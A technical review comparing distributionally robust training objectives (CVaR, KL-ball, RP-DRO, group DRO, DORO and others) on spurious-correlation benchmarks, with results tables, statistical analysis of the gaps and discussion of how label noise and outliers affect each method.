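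Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing and only their direction can converge. For a linear classifier, the limit is the maximum-margin direction, in which the training example closest to the decision boundary is as far from it as possible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that fixed weights don't affect this direction because a weight of 3 has the same effect as including the example three times, and copies don't move the boundary with the largest margin.

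The shape of the logistic loss also shows why weights matter less as the margins grow. At a large margin u, the loss is close to e^(−u), and multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(u − log w)), which is equivalent to reducing the margin by a fixed amount, log w. Even an 86-fold weight, enough to put all the weight on Waterbirds' smallest group, reduces the margin by only 4.5. CVaR fails the conditions of Zhai and colleagues' theorem here too, but it probably has the same limit, because it is never more than n times the average loss and the effect of a constant factor shrinks as the margins grow.

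The theory does not closely match the networks in the experiments. No result covers wide networks trained with the logistic loss and no regularisation, because the linear approximation breaks down as the parameters grow. The theorems also assume very long training of a fully connected network from a random start, whereas ResNet50 and BERT start from pretrained features and train for a limited time. Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds suggests that weighting the data can affect real networks that fit all of it. Convergence can also be extremely slow. In a logistic-loss version of the six-digit test, training stalled after the loss became too small for the computer to represent, with the directions still about 0.06 apart.

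The theorems do not apply to early stopping, which worked well on all three data sets in 2019. Zhai and colleagues agree that it works on what they call easy tasks, but they cite benchmark studies in which reweighting did not significantly outperform ERM even with early stopping. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on representation learning, Zhai (2025) still concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

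### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the loss rather than the size of the model. They replace the tail with a power of the margin u, such as 1/u. An example with weight w then has loss w/u, so an example with twice the weight needs twice the margin to have the same loss, however large the margins become. They prove that, for linear classifiers trained with this kind of loss, the limiting direction depends on the weights.

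Their error bounds are for a different problem, in which one class is τ times as common as the other in training but equally common in use. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least 1/8. With the heavier tail, the bound on the error can fall to zero as the data grow if the rare class gets a weight of about τ³ instead of the usual τ, or about 1,000 instead of 10 when the imbalance is 10 to 1. The larger weight keeps the two classes' gradients balanced during training.

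They also trained networks without regularisation until they fitted all the training data. One test used photographs of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and the other used 2% of CelebA, which left 33 blond men. Over ten runs, networks trained with the weighted heavy-tailed loss were significantly more accurate on both tests than those trained with the weighted standard loss, by up to 9 points. Raising the weights to a higher power improved results further with the heavy-tailed loss but did almost nothing with the standard loss. Early stopping also improved results with the standard loss, so a heavier tail matters most when the aim is to fit all the training data.

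### Smaller models and smaller training sets

Using a smaller model is another way to prevent a perfect fit. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with the same total weight on every group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, compared with 42.4% for the best model that fitted all the training data. Average error, by contrast, fell as model size increased on both data sets.

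Simulations with 3,000 training points suggest when large models do worse than small ones on the worst group. With 90% of the points in the majority, large models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Large models did best once the experimenters replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. The paper's explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that memorise few examples. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority, whereas one that relies on a noisy core feature may have to memorise many examples from every group.

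This suggests removing majority examples instead of giving them less weight. In the invented example, keeping only five majority examples cancels the spurious feature. The model still fits all ten training examples, but it outputs 0.15 on new examples from both groups. CVaR's zero weights do not have this effect because an example gets weight again as soon as its loss is among the highest.

On the image data, a large model trained on less than 5% of the examples did about as well as a small model trained on all of them, both on average and on the worst group. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave 224 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA. Subsampling therefore lets a large model fit all its training data without losing accuracy on the worst group, but it requires group labels and discards most of the data.

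*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ERM has a trade-off between the model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss on data like the training data, where that feature is useful. Choosing the regularisation strength that gives the lowest average loss may therefore leave some of that reliance in place.

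## Which objective does best on biased data in side-by-side tests?

In 2022, Michel and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of these objectives, testing RP-DRO against ERM, χ²-DRO, CVaR, the unrestricted KL adversary and group DRO. For each data set, they used the same type of classifier, batch size and number of epochs for every method. They trained a small recurrent network on BiasedSST and a pretrained ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA. Only group DRO used group labels, both for training and for choosing the final model on the validation data.

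These are the accuracies in per cent, with means and standard deviations over five runs with different random seeds:

| Method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 68.3 ± 2.0 | 89.2 ± 0.4 | 40.3 ± 2.3 | 95.9 ± 0.1 |
| χ²-DRO | 4.7 ± 1.6 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 68.5 ± 0.7 | 89.6 ± 0.6 | 41.8 ± 2.0 | 95.9 ± 0.1 |
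| CVaR | 24.4 ± 6.8 | 89.0 ± 3.7 | 44.7 ± 14.3 | 71.9 ± 10.3 | 36.0 ± 7.5 | 94.6 ± 0.6 |
| KL ball | 28.1 ± 2.2 | 92.5 ± 1.6 | 72.2 ± 1.0 | 90.5 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 3.6 | 95.7 ± 0.1 |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 ± 7.3 | 86.6 ± 3.0 | 73.5 ± 3.0 | 90.2 ± 0.7 | 55.8 ± 9.2 | 93.1 ± 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 77.9 ± 4.5 | 85.6 ± 1.0 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 92.6 ± 0.4 |

Group DRO has the highest worst-group accuracy on all three data sets, followed by RP-DRO and the KL ball. CVaR comes next on BiasedSST but last on both image data sets, below ERM. P-DRO, an older method that uses a language model as its adversary, has results only for text. Its worst-group accuracy on BiasedSST was 35.0% ± 9.4, between the KL ball and RP-DRO.

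The BiasedSST figures for ERM, the KL ball, P-DRO and group DRO date from 2021, so that comparison combines older and newer runs.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

The standard deviations describe how much single runs differ. To compare two methods, what matters is the uncertainty in the difference between their averages. With five runs each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of that difference is about

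$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}$$

On BiasedSST, for example, the KL ball is 3.7 points ahead of CVaR with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be chance. With so few runs, a gap should be at least two and a half standard errors or so before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The next table gives the gaps in worst-group accuracy, calculated from the published means, with the number of standard errors in brackets:

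| Gap | BiasedSST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ²-DRO over ERM | +2.5 (3.0) | +0.2 (0.2) | +1.5 (1.1) |
| CVaR over ERM | +22.3 (7.2) | −23.6 (3.7) | −4.3 (1.2) |
| KL ball over ERM | +26.0 (24) | +3.9 (3.9) | +3.0 (1.6) |
| KL ball over CVaR | +3.7 (1.2) | +27.5 (4.3) | +7.3 (2.0) |
| RP-DRO over KL ball | +22.6 (6.6) | +1.3 (0.9) | +12.5 (2.8) |
| Group DRO over RP-DRO | +17.0 (4.8) | +12.1 (8.6) | +33.4 (8.1) |

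Only group DRO's lead is clear on every data set. RP-DRO's advantage over the KL ball is clear on BiasedSST, borderline on CelebA and absent on Waterbirds. CVaR's drop below ERM is probably real on Waterbirds but may be chance on CelebA.

Every run used the same test images, so the spread between seeds doesn't include the error from the choice of those images. CelebA's worst group, blond men, has only 180 of them. On average, ERM classified about 73 correctly, the KL ball 78, RP-DRO 100 and group DRO 161. For a model that gets 100 right, the choice of images adds a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. RP-DRO's lead over the KL ball is 22 images, so it's less certain than the table suggests, but group DRO's lead is far too large for this error to matter.

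The gains on BiasedSST also depend on which ERM result is the baseline. CVaR and the KL ball would both do worse than ERM if the baseline were the 33.0% that ERM scored in the paper's batch-size experiment. In that experiment, RP-DRO led ERM by 11 points at the same batch size, instead of 49, and even that lead is uncertain because there were only three runs. The choice of baseline does not change how the robust methods rank against each other.

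### What do the gains cost in average accuracy?

On BiasedSST, the KL ball gained 26 points of worst-group accuracy and lost 2.6 points of average accuracy. RP-DRO gained 49 and lost 8.5, and group DRO gained 66 and lost 17.2. CVaR did worse than the KL ball on both measures, gaining slightly less and losing 6.1.

Some loss of average accuracy is hard to avoid on this data set. ERM's average of 95.1% is almost exactly what a classifier would score using only the prefix. A classifier that doesn't use the prefix has to rely on the words of the review, from which a small recurrent network predicts the label much less reliably.

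On Waterbirds, the KL ball and RP-DRO gained about a point of average accuracy, and group DRO lost almost nothing. The models may still have become somewhat worse on the kinds of images that are common in training. The test set is balanced, so the minority groups count for half of the average, and gains on them can outweigh such a loss.

CelebA's test set has nearly the same proportions as its training set, so its averages do show a trade-off. RP-DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 15.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.8, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 48.9 points and lowered the average by 3.3. RP-DRO's average accuracy also varied by 3.9 points between runs, far more than any other method's on this data set, so a single model trained with it could do noticeably better or worse than the table shows.

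### Why might the KL ball beat CVaR?

At matching settings, the KL ball contains every reweighting that CVaR allows and many that are more extreme. The KL ball still had the higher mean on all three data sets and smaller spreads between runs, although only its lead on Waterbirds is clear. This suggests that extreme weights were not the main problem, since CVaR should have done better if they were. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

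One possibility is that the settings did not match. A KL radius of κ corresponds to CVaR at α = e^(−κ), so the four radii that Michel and colleagues tried correspond to these values:

| KL radius κ | Matching α for CVaR |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

CVaR at α = 0.1 uses a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, which is more than any of the first three radii allows. The KL ball may therefore have been the milder adversary in practice. Its smallest radius is close to ERM, so the selection procedure could also fall back on something near ERM when stronger adversaries did badly. The paper doesn't list the values of α tried for CVaR or the radius selected for the KL ball, so this explanation can't be checked from the published results.

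Another possibility is that CVaR discards too much data. In a batch of 32 images, CVaR at α = 0.1 learns from only the worst three or four. The KL adversary gives every image some weight, so the network keeps learning from the easier ones too, at least when the radius is moderate. Discarding too much data would fit CVaR's results on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 17 points and varied by 10 points between runs. Training seems to have gone badly overall, since a model that had only traded accuracy on one group for accuracy on another would not usually lose so much on both measures. However, Levy and colleagues found that linear classifiers lost little accuracy with CVaR batches of more than 10, so small batches may not be enough to explain the failure.

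The results for χ²-DRO also suggest that settings matter more than the shape of the uncertainty set. χ²-DRO lies between CVaR and the KL ball, yet it behaved almost exactly like ERM on all three data sets, which is what a χ² ball with a small radius would produce.

### Why does RP-DRO do better than the loss-only adversaries?

Michel and colleagues suggest that a parametric adversary learns a systematic pattern of failure more easily than it picks out individual hard or mislabelled examples. As evidence, they list the ten BiasedSST validation reviews that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most after one epoch, and the ten with the highest losses, which a loss-only adversary would weight most.

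All ten reviews that RP-DRO favoured are positive reviews with the prefix, one of the two minority groups. Six of the ten high-loss reviews also come from the minority groups, which together make up only about 5% of the data. Five of the six are negative reviews without the prefix, the other minority group (one reads "that's a cheat"), and the sixth is a positive review with the prefix. Michel and colleagues, however, describe the ten high-loss reviews as simply more difficult.

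The lists support the claim that RP-DRO concentrates on a pattern, but they also show that high losses tend to occur on minority examples. Unlike RP-DRO, the loss-only adversary would spread its weight over both minority groups and some ordinary reviews. Ten examples from one model are little evidence, and the losses come from a classifier already trained with RP-DRO, so a classifier trained with CVaR or the KL ball might have high losses on different examples.

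### The baseline that was not Topic CVaR

The 2021 paper on P-DRO included another baseline, the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues with ten topics as the groups. It scored 5.2% ± 1.5 on the worst group of BiasedSST, hardly better than ERM. Michel and colleagues originally called this baseline "Topic CVaR", after the method of Oren and colleagues, but corrected the name to "Topic DRO" in a 2022 footnote. The score is therefore not evidence about CVaR, with or without topics.

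The topics could not have helped much even if they had captured the spurious feature. Topic models usually ignore very common words such as "so", but Michel and colleagues kept those words for BiasedSST to let the topics capture it.

If the topic model had separated the reviews with the prefix from those without it, and the two labels were equally common, the prefix would predict the label correctly for 95% of the reviews in each topic. A model that relied on the prefix would be wrong on 5% of each topic, so its worst-topic error would equal its average error, and group DRO over topics would have no worse topic to upweight. The failure becomes visible only when the groups combine the prefix with the label, as in the group DRO row of the main table.

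### CVaR when the experimenters tune it with group labels

CVaR looks better in an earlier comparison. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tested it on four data sets and chose the settings of every method by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Neither ERM nor CVaR had group labels in training. These are the test accuracies, for which the paper gives no standard deviations:

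| Data set | ERM, worst group | CVaR, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | CVaR, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 82.5% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

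CVaR matches or exceeds ERM on all four data sets, but only its gain on CelebA is large, and its average accuracy there was 13 points lower than ERM's. Group DRO gained more than twice as much on CelebA and lost less than 3 points of average accuracy. Group DRO's worst-group figures for the first three data sets equal the best results that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019, so they are probably reprinted from that paper. On CivilComments, group DRO trained on four groups (toxic or not, any identity mentioned or not), and Liu and colleagues note that balancing only the labels did about as well.

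Differences in how the final model was chosen could explain much of the disagreement with the 2022 results. When Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR for average accuracy instead, it scored 36.1% on CelebA's worst group, almost the same as the 36.0% in the 2022 comparison.

The average accuracies for Waterbirds are not comparable because the two papers weight the four groups differently. Weighting the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for ERM by each group's share of the training data gives 97.3%, the average in the table, whereas weighting them by share of the test data gives 85.9%. The 2022 paper uses the test set as it is, which is why ERM's average there is only 89.2%.

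### Which examples does CVaR select?

Liu and colleagues also measured which examples fell within the worst fraction α during CVaR training. This set changes at every step. JTT ("just train twice"), their two-stage method mentioned earlier, instead retrains with extra weight on a fixed set, the examples that a first ERM model got wrong.

On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, so CVaR's worst fraction contained 959 of the 4,795 training images. At some points in training, the worst fraction included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land, compared with nearly 90% for JTT's fixed set. The paper reports that this group made up between 1% and 10% of the worst fraction, but 10% is impossible if the fraction contained exactly 959 images, because all 56 waterbirds on land would make up only 5.8% of it.

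On CelebA, the best α for CVaR was 0.00852, which corresponds to 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The training data contain 1,387 blond men, so the value probably came from the group counts. Ideally, CVaR's set of highest-loss images would have consisted entirely of blond men, but it contained only 13% of them, so about seven in eight of its images came from other groups. JTT's much larger set contained nearly 95% of the blond men. An α this small also puts all the weight on the highest-loss image in any minibatch of up to 117 images.

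On MultiNLI, where the best α was 0.5, CVaR gave the worst group a shrinking share of the weight as training went on. CVaR at α = 0.5 is also only mildly different from ERM, which helps explain why the two scored almost the same.

To test whether the moving set was to blame, Liu and colleagues made JTT behave more like CVaR by recomputing its set during the second round of training on Waterbirds:

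| Set recomputed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Every 50 epochs | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Every 30 epochs | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| Every 20 epochs | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Every 10 epochs | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Frequent updates did clearly worse than rare ones, although updating every 10 epochs did better than every 20, and the paper reports no repeated runs. This is the strongest evidence that emphasizing whichever examples currently have high loss is itself harmful, because nearly everything else about the method stayed the same. It agrees with the earlier case B, where a model that had learned the core feature had its high losses outside the minority.

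### A larger benchmark

*Change is Hard* compared 20 methods in 2023, including ERM, CVaR and group DRO. For each method and data set, it tried 16 random settings and reran the best one with three seeds. For CVaR, it searched values of α from 0.01 to 1.

The benchmark has one series of results without any group labels and another with them. In the first, group DRO used the class labels as its groups, and the final model was the one with the highest accuracy on its worst class in the validation data. In the second, group DRO trained on the real groups, and the choice of model used worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. This makes every method in the second series look better than it would in practice. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

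| Data set | ERM, no group labels | CVaR, no group labels | Group DRO on classes | ERM, chosen with group labels | CVaR, chosen with group labels | Group DRO on groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 73.1 ± 0.4 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 78.6 ± 1.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 ± 0.8 | 60.2 ± 3.0 | 68.3 ± 0.9 | 62.6 ± 1.5 | 64.1 ± 2.8 | 89.0 ± 0.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 48.2 ± 3.4 | 64.1 ± 0.8 | 66.8 ± 0.5 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 76.0 ± 0.7 |
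| CivilComments | 63.2 ± 1.2 | 62.9 ± 3.8 | 61.5 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.1 | 68.7 ± 1.3 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |

*Change is Hard* reports a score of 75.5% for CVaR on Waterbirds, without group labels in training or validation. This is close to the 75.9% that Liu and colleagues found and 31 points above the 2022 result, so CVaR does not always do badly on this data set. The low score in 2022 could come from the choice of α or from how the model was selected. On MultiNLI, however, CVaR without group labels fell 18 points below ERM. Across the benchmark's 12 data sets, it averaged 57.8%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. It beat ERM on five of them but, as on MultiNLI, did far worse on a set of clinical notes.

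With real groups, group DRO beat CVaR by 25 points on CelebA and 13 on MultiNLI. Its leads of 3.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.9 on CivilComments are within the noise for three runs. Group DRO's Waterbirds score of 85.6% in the 2022 comparison is also lower than the 91.4% it reached in 2019. Too little regularisation may be part of the reason, since the settings listed as searched for image models include learning rates and batch sizes but no ℓ2 penalty. Reweighting each example by the inverse of its group's size, a much simpler method, reached 86.9% in the same series.

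Group DRO with classes as the groups helped most where the classes were unequal in size. Only 15% of CelebA's training images show blond people, so giving that class more weight also gives more weight to blond men. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% with ERM to 74.7%. But resampling the classes to equal size worked about as well, averaging 64.3% over the 12 data sets compared with 64.5% for group DRO. So when classes are used in place of the real groups, group DRO's gains over ERM seem to come from balancing the labels.

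Neither *Change is Hard* nor *Just Train Twice* includes the KL ball, so the evidence that it beats CVaR comes only from the 2022 experiment. CVaR did unusually badly on Waterbirds in that experiment. These comparisons all date from 2021 to 2023 and use small recurrent networks, ResNet50 and BERT, so they rank the objectives only for models of that period.

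## What do label noise and outliers do to each objective?

Wrong labels and neglected groups can both produce high losses, so an objective that uses only losses can't separate them. The shortcut model in the earlier example has a loss of 0.1 on the majority, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.90. If an annotator had recorded the other label for one of these examples, its loss would be about 2.4, not far below the minority's 3.1. A wrong label on a minority example agrees with the shortcut, so it lowers the loss to about 0.05.

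If 5% of all labels were wrong, the high-loss examples would be half correctly labelled minority examples and half mislabelled majority examples. An adversary that upweights those minority examples also upweights the mislabelled ones.

### How many wrong labels does it take?

Suppose that a fraction η of the labels is wrong in every group, and that a classifier gives the true label of every example the same probability p, without memorising individual errors. Its loss is −log p on correctly labelled examples and −log(1 − p) on the others. An adversary that raises the total weight of the wrong labels from η to m turns the objective into

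$$-(1-m)\log p \;-\; m \log(1-p)$$

If mislabelled examples carry a fixed share m of the weight, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives the true label probability p = 1 − m. ERM keeps m equal to the fraction of wrong labels, η, so its classifier favours the true label as long as η is below one half. But once the adversary can raise m to one half, the best choice is p = 0.5. The classifier then learns nothing, because any confidence in the true labels would let the adversary raise the loss by moving weight to the wrong ones.

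CVaR's cap gives m = η/α, which reaches one half at η = α/2. For the KL ball, setting m to one half in the divergence limit gives

$$\eta(1-\eta) = \tfrac{1}{4}e^{-2\kappa}$$

These are the resulting limits:

| Objective | Share of wrong labels at which p = 0.5 becomes optimal |
|---|---|
| ERM | 50% |
| Group DRO, equal noise in every group | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 25% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5% |
| KL ball, κ = 0.1 | 29% |
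| KL ball, κ = 1 | 3.5% |
| KL ball, κ = log 10 | 0.25% |

The result in the last row occurs because the KL ball allows very large weights on a few examples. The calculation assumes an exact adversary over the whole data set, so minibatch training will not match it exactly.

### Random labels in BiasedSST

Michel and colleagues saw a similar collapse in 2022. They replaced BiasedSST training labels with random ones, raising the probability of replacement from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. At a probability of 0.1, the average accuracy of the loss-only methods (CVaR, χ²-DRO and the KL ball) fell from about 85% to about 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5 points. The loss-only methods' accuracy in every group moved rapidly towards 50%, as the calculation predicts for their radius of 1. RP-DRO's accuracy also fell in every group, but much more slowly.

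At a noise rate of 0.5, all the methods performed at chance, which suggests that replacing a label with a "random" one always flipped it. If half of the replacements had been correct, only a quarter of the labels would have been wrong, and the methods could still have learned a lot from the data.

The result supports Michel and colleagues' view that a parametric adversary favours systematic failures, but RP-DRO's objective does not guarantee this. Its adversary takes both the review and the label as input, so a network that had learned to judge sentiment could give a high weight to a hostile review mislabelled "positive". RP-DRO's tolerance for noise, like its other advantages, therefore probably depends on not fully training the adversary.

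The test also used only one setting per method, with five seeds and group-labelled validation. A milder KL adversary might have performed much better, since the calculated limit at κ = 0.1 is 29% wrong labels.

### Outliers in the COMPAS data

Similar problems can occur on real data without added noise. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The training set had 5,049 examples, and the four overlapping groups were white, other races, male and female. Networks trained with CVaR and χ²-DRO were less accurate than those trained with ERM, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working properly.

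Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers were responsible by repeatedly training a new ERM model and removing the 200 training examples with the highest losses. After five rounds, they had removed 1,000 examples, about a fifth of the data. CVaR and χ²-DRO then trained stably and performed well. When the researchers randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM's accuracy barely changed, but both robust objectives became inaccurate and unstable again.

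The removal step is weaker evidence than the flipping step. ERM gets only about 69% of the COMPAS test examples right, so many of the 1,000 removed examples were probably accurate records of people whose behaviour the features don't predict. Removing them makes the task easier, whether or not they were errors. In the flipping step, the experimenters knew they had added errors and changed nothing else. At α = 0.5, the best value for COMPAS in the paper's main experiments, the flipped examples could make up 40% of CVaR's tail.

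### DORO: trim first, then take the worst case

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), removes the most extreme losses before computing the worst case. Each training step does the following:

1. Compute the losses of the n examples in the batch and sort them.
2. Drop the highest ones, a fraction ε of the batch, rounded down to a whole number of examples.
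3. Compute CVaR or the χ² worst case on the remaining examples.
4. Update the model to reduce that value.

The four examples from earlier have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. With ε = 0.25, DORO drops the example with loss 3.0. CVaR at α = 0.5 then averages the worst half of the remaining three, or one and a half examples, which gives (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)/1.5 = 0.4, compared with 1.75 when all four are kept. The dropped example can return at a later step if its loss is no longer among the highest.

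The guarantee assumes that the training distribution is a mixture of a clean distribution P, with share 1 − ε, and an arbitrary outlier distribution, with share ε. The user has to choose an ε at least as large as the true share of outliers. If θ̂ minimises the CVaR version of DORO on the contaminated distribution, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta; P) - \min_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta; P) \;\le\; \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}$$

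where σ is that model's root-mean-square loss on clean data. At ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.71σ. If the losses have bounded higher moments, the dependence on ε improves from a square root towards a straight line. The rate for χ²-DRO is worse, because its weights grow with the loss. The theorem is about the exact minimiser, which training a neural network may not find.

A second theorem bounds the worst-group loss on clean data by three times the CVaR-DORO value or 3σ√(ε/(1−ε))/α, whichever is larger, where α is the share of the smallest group. Even without the theorem, every model's worst-group loss is at most σ/√α, because the mean squared loss within a group of share α can't exceed σ²/α. The theorem therefore adds information only when ε is below about α/9. For blond men in CelebA, that means an ε below 0.1%, about a fifth of the value that worked best in the experiments.

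Those experiments used 16 overlapping groups on both CelebA and CivilComments. These are the test accuracies in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the means, after tuning with group-labelled validation:

| Method | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 92.0 ± 0.2 |
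| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 | 89.1 ± 0.8 |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 92.9 ± 0.5 | 68.0 ± 2.1 | 90.5 ± 0.7 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 83.9 ± 1.4 | 65.6 ± 1.5 | 90.1 ± 0.9 |
| χ²-DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 82.2 ± 1.2 | 67.2 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 1.1 |

The clearest success is CVaR-DORO on CelebA, where accuracy rose by about 6 points on the worst group and 10 on average. On CivilComments, CVaR-DORO's 4-point lead over CVaR is within the noise. The paper claims a consistent improvement on both measures, but χ²-DORO had lower average accuracy on CelebA than χ²-DRO. DORO also had an extra setting to tune.

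Trimming made CVaR training steadier, but it was still less steady than ERM. Across the epochs of a CelebA run, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for CVaR-DORO and 9 for ERM.

### Trimming can remove the minority

Zhai and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than DORO from the contaminated data alone. Their proof compares two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a loss of 4 on 1% of the data and 0 elsewhere, while model B has a loss of 0.2 everywhere. If the 1% are genuine examples, A's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.4 and B's is 0.2, so B is better. If they are outliers, A's CVaR on the clean data is 0 and B's is still 0.2, so A is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so any rule for choosing between the models will, in one case, pick the one whose CVaR is 0.2 higher.

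CelebA comes close to this situation. The best CVaR-DORO setting dropped two images from each batch of 400, which contains 3.4 blond men on average. If the two highest losses both belonged to blond men, trimming would discard more than half of that group's images in an average batch. Worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.005, then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of CelebA's labels are wrong, but the peak could also be the point beyond which discarding minority images hurts worst-group accuracy more than discarding errors helps.

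Both versions of DORO did best at α = 0.25 when ε was 0.01, far above the value expected from theory, which is around 0.008, the smallest group's share. A larger tail dilutes both the outliers that trimming misses and the minority group. At α = 0.2, the tail of a trimmed batch holds about 80 images, and typically at most three or four of them would show blond men. Liu and colleagues had chosen α = 0.0085 for plain CVaR on the same data, so the best value seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

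In his 2025 thesis, Zhai still describes DRO as very sensitive to outliers and doubts that the many methods proposed for it generalise better under distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) likewise treats the combination of subpopulation shift and outliers as a weakness of f-divergence objectives.

### Group DRO and noisy groups

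Group DRO's adversary can't give mislabelled examples more weight than the rest of their group, so equal noise in every group does less harm in principle. But noise averages out only in large groups. If each Waterbirds label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the share of wrong labels among the 3,498 landbirds on land will almost always be between 9% and 11%. Among the 56 waterbirds on land, it could easily be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Group DRO may also give that small group, including its mislabelled images, a very high weight.

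A wrong label can also put an example in the wrong group, since the label is part of the group's definition. If 10% of the labels were flipped, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled as waterbirds on land, outnumbering the 50 or so real ones by seven to one. Group DRO would then put most of that group's weight on mislabelled landbirds.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimising the largest regret to keep the noisiest group from dominating training. Regret is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss that any available model reaches there. In the paper's example, which has one clean distribution and one noisy one, ordinary DRO has a worst regret of 0.21 and the new objective 0.03. Two models could produce these figures, one with losses of 0.21 on the clean distribution and 0.25 on the noisy one, and the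 other with losses of 0 and 0.28. DRO would pick the first because its worst loss is lower, although the second is only 0.03 worse on the noisy distribution and 0.21 better on the clean one.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) makes the same criticism of group DRO, and Oren and colleagues' adjusted losses had the same purpose. The lowest possible loss is unknown, but in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimate it during training and show that they can control the resulting bias for convex problems. For a neural network that can memorise 56 images, the lowest training loss is close to zero however noisy the labels are, so subtracting it would change almost nothing.

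*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) tested a faster regret-based method on CelebA. The method had lower group regret than group DRO when groups had different amounts of added noise, but slightly higher regret without added noise.

### Weights that do not depend on the loss

Losses alone can't separate errors from minorities, but a small set of trustworthy examples might. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, build their method, POTER, on such a set. It computes the weights before training the classifier:

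1. Take validation examples with clean labels and known groups as a reference set. For Waterbirds, these are normally the 599 images of birds against the "wrong" background.
2. Convert all the images to feature vectors with a pretrained network.
3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples' probability onto the reference examples, where the cost is the squared distance between feature vectors. This is an optimal transport problem.
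4. Give each training example a score fᵢ, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
5. Weight each example in proportion to exp(−fᵢ/τ), then give the classes equal total weight, limit the largest weights and train once with weighted ERM.

The formula resembles the KL adversary's exp(ℓᵢ/τ), but with a negated transport score in place of the loss. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" would have a high loss, but it gets a low weight because its features are far from those of the reference waterbirds on land. Without added noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, compared with 1 under uniform weighting.

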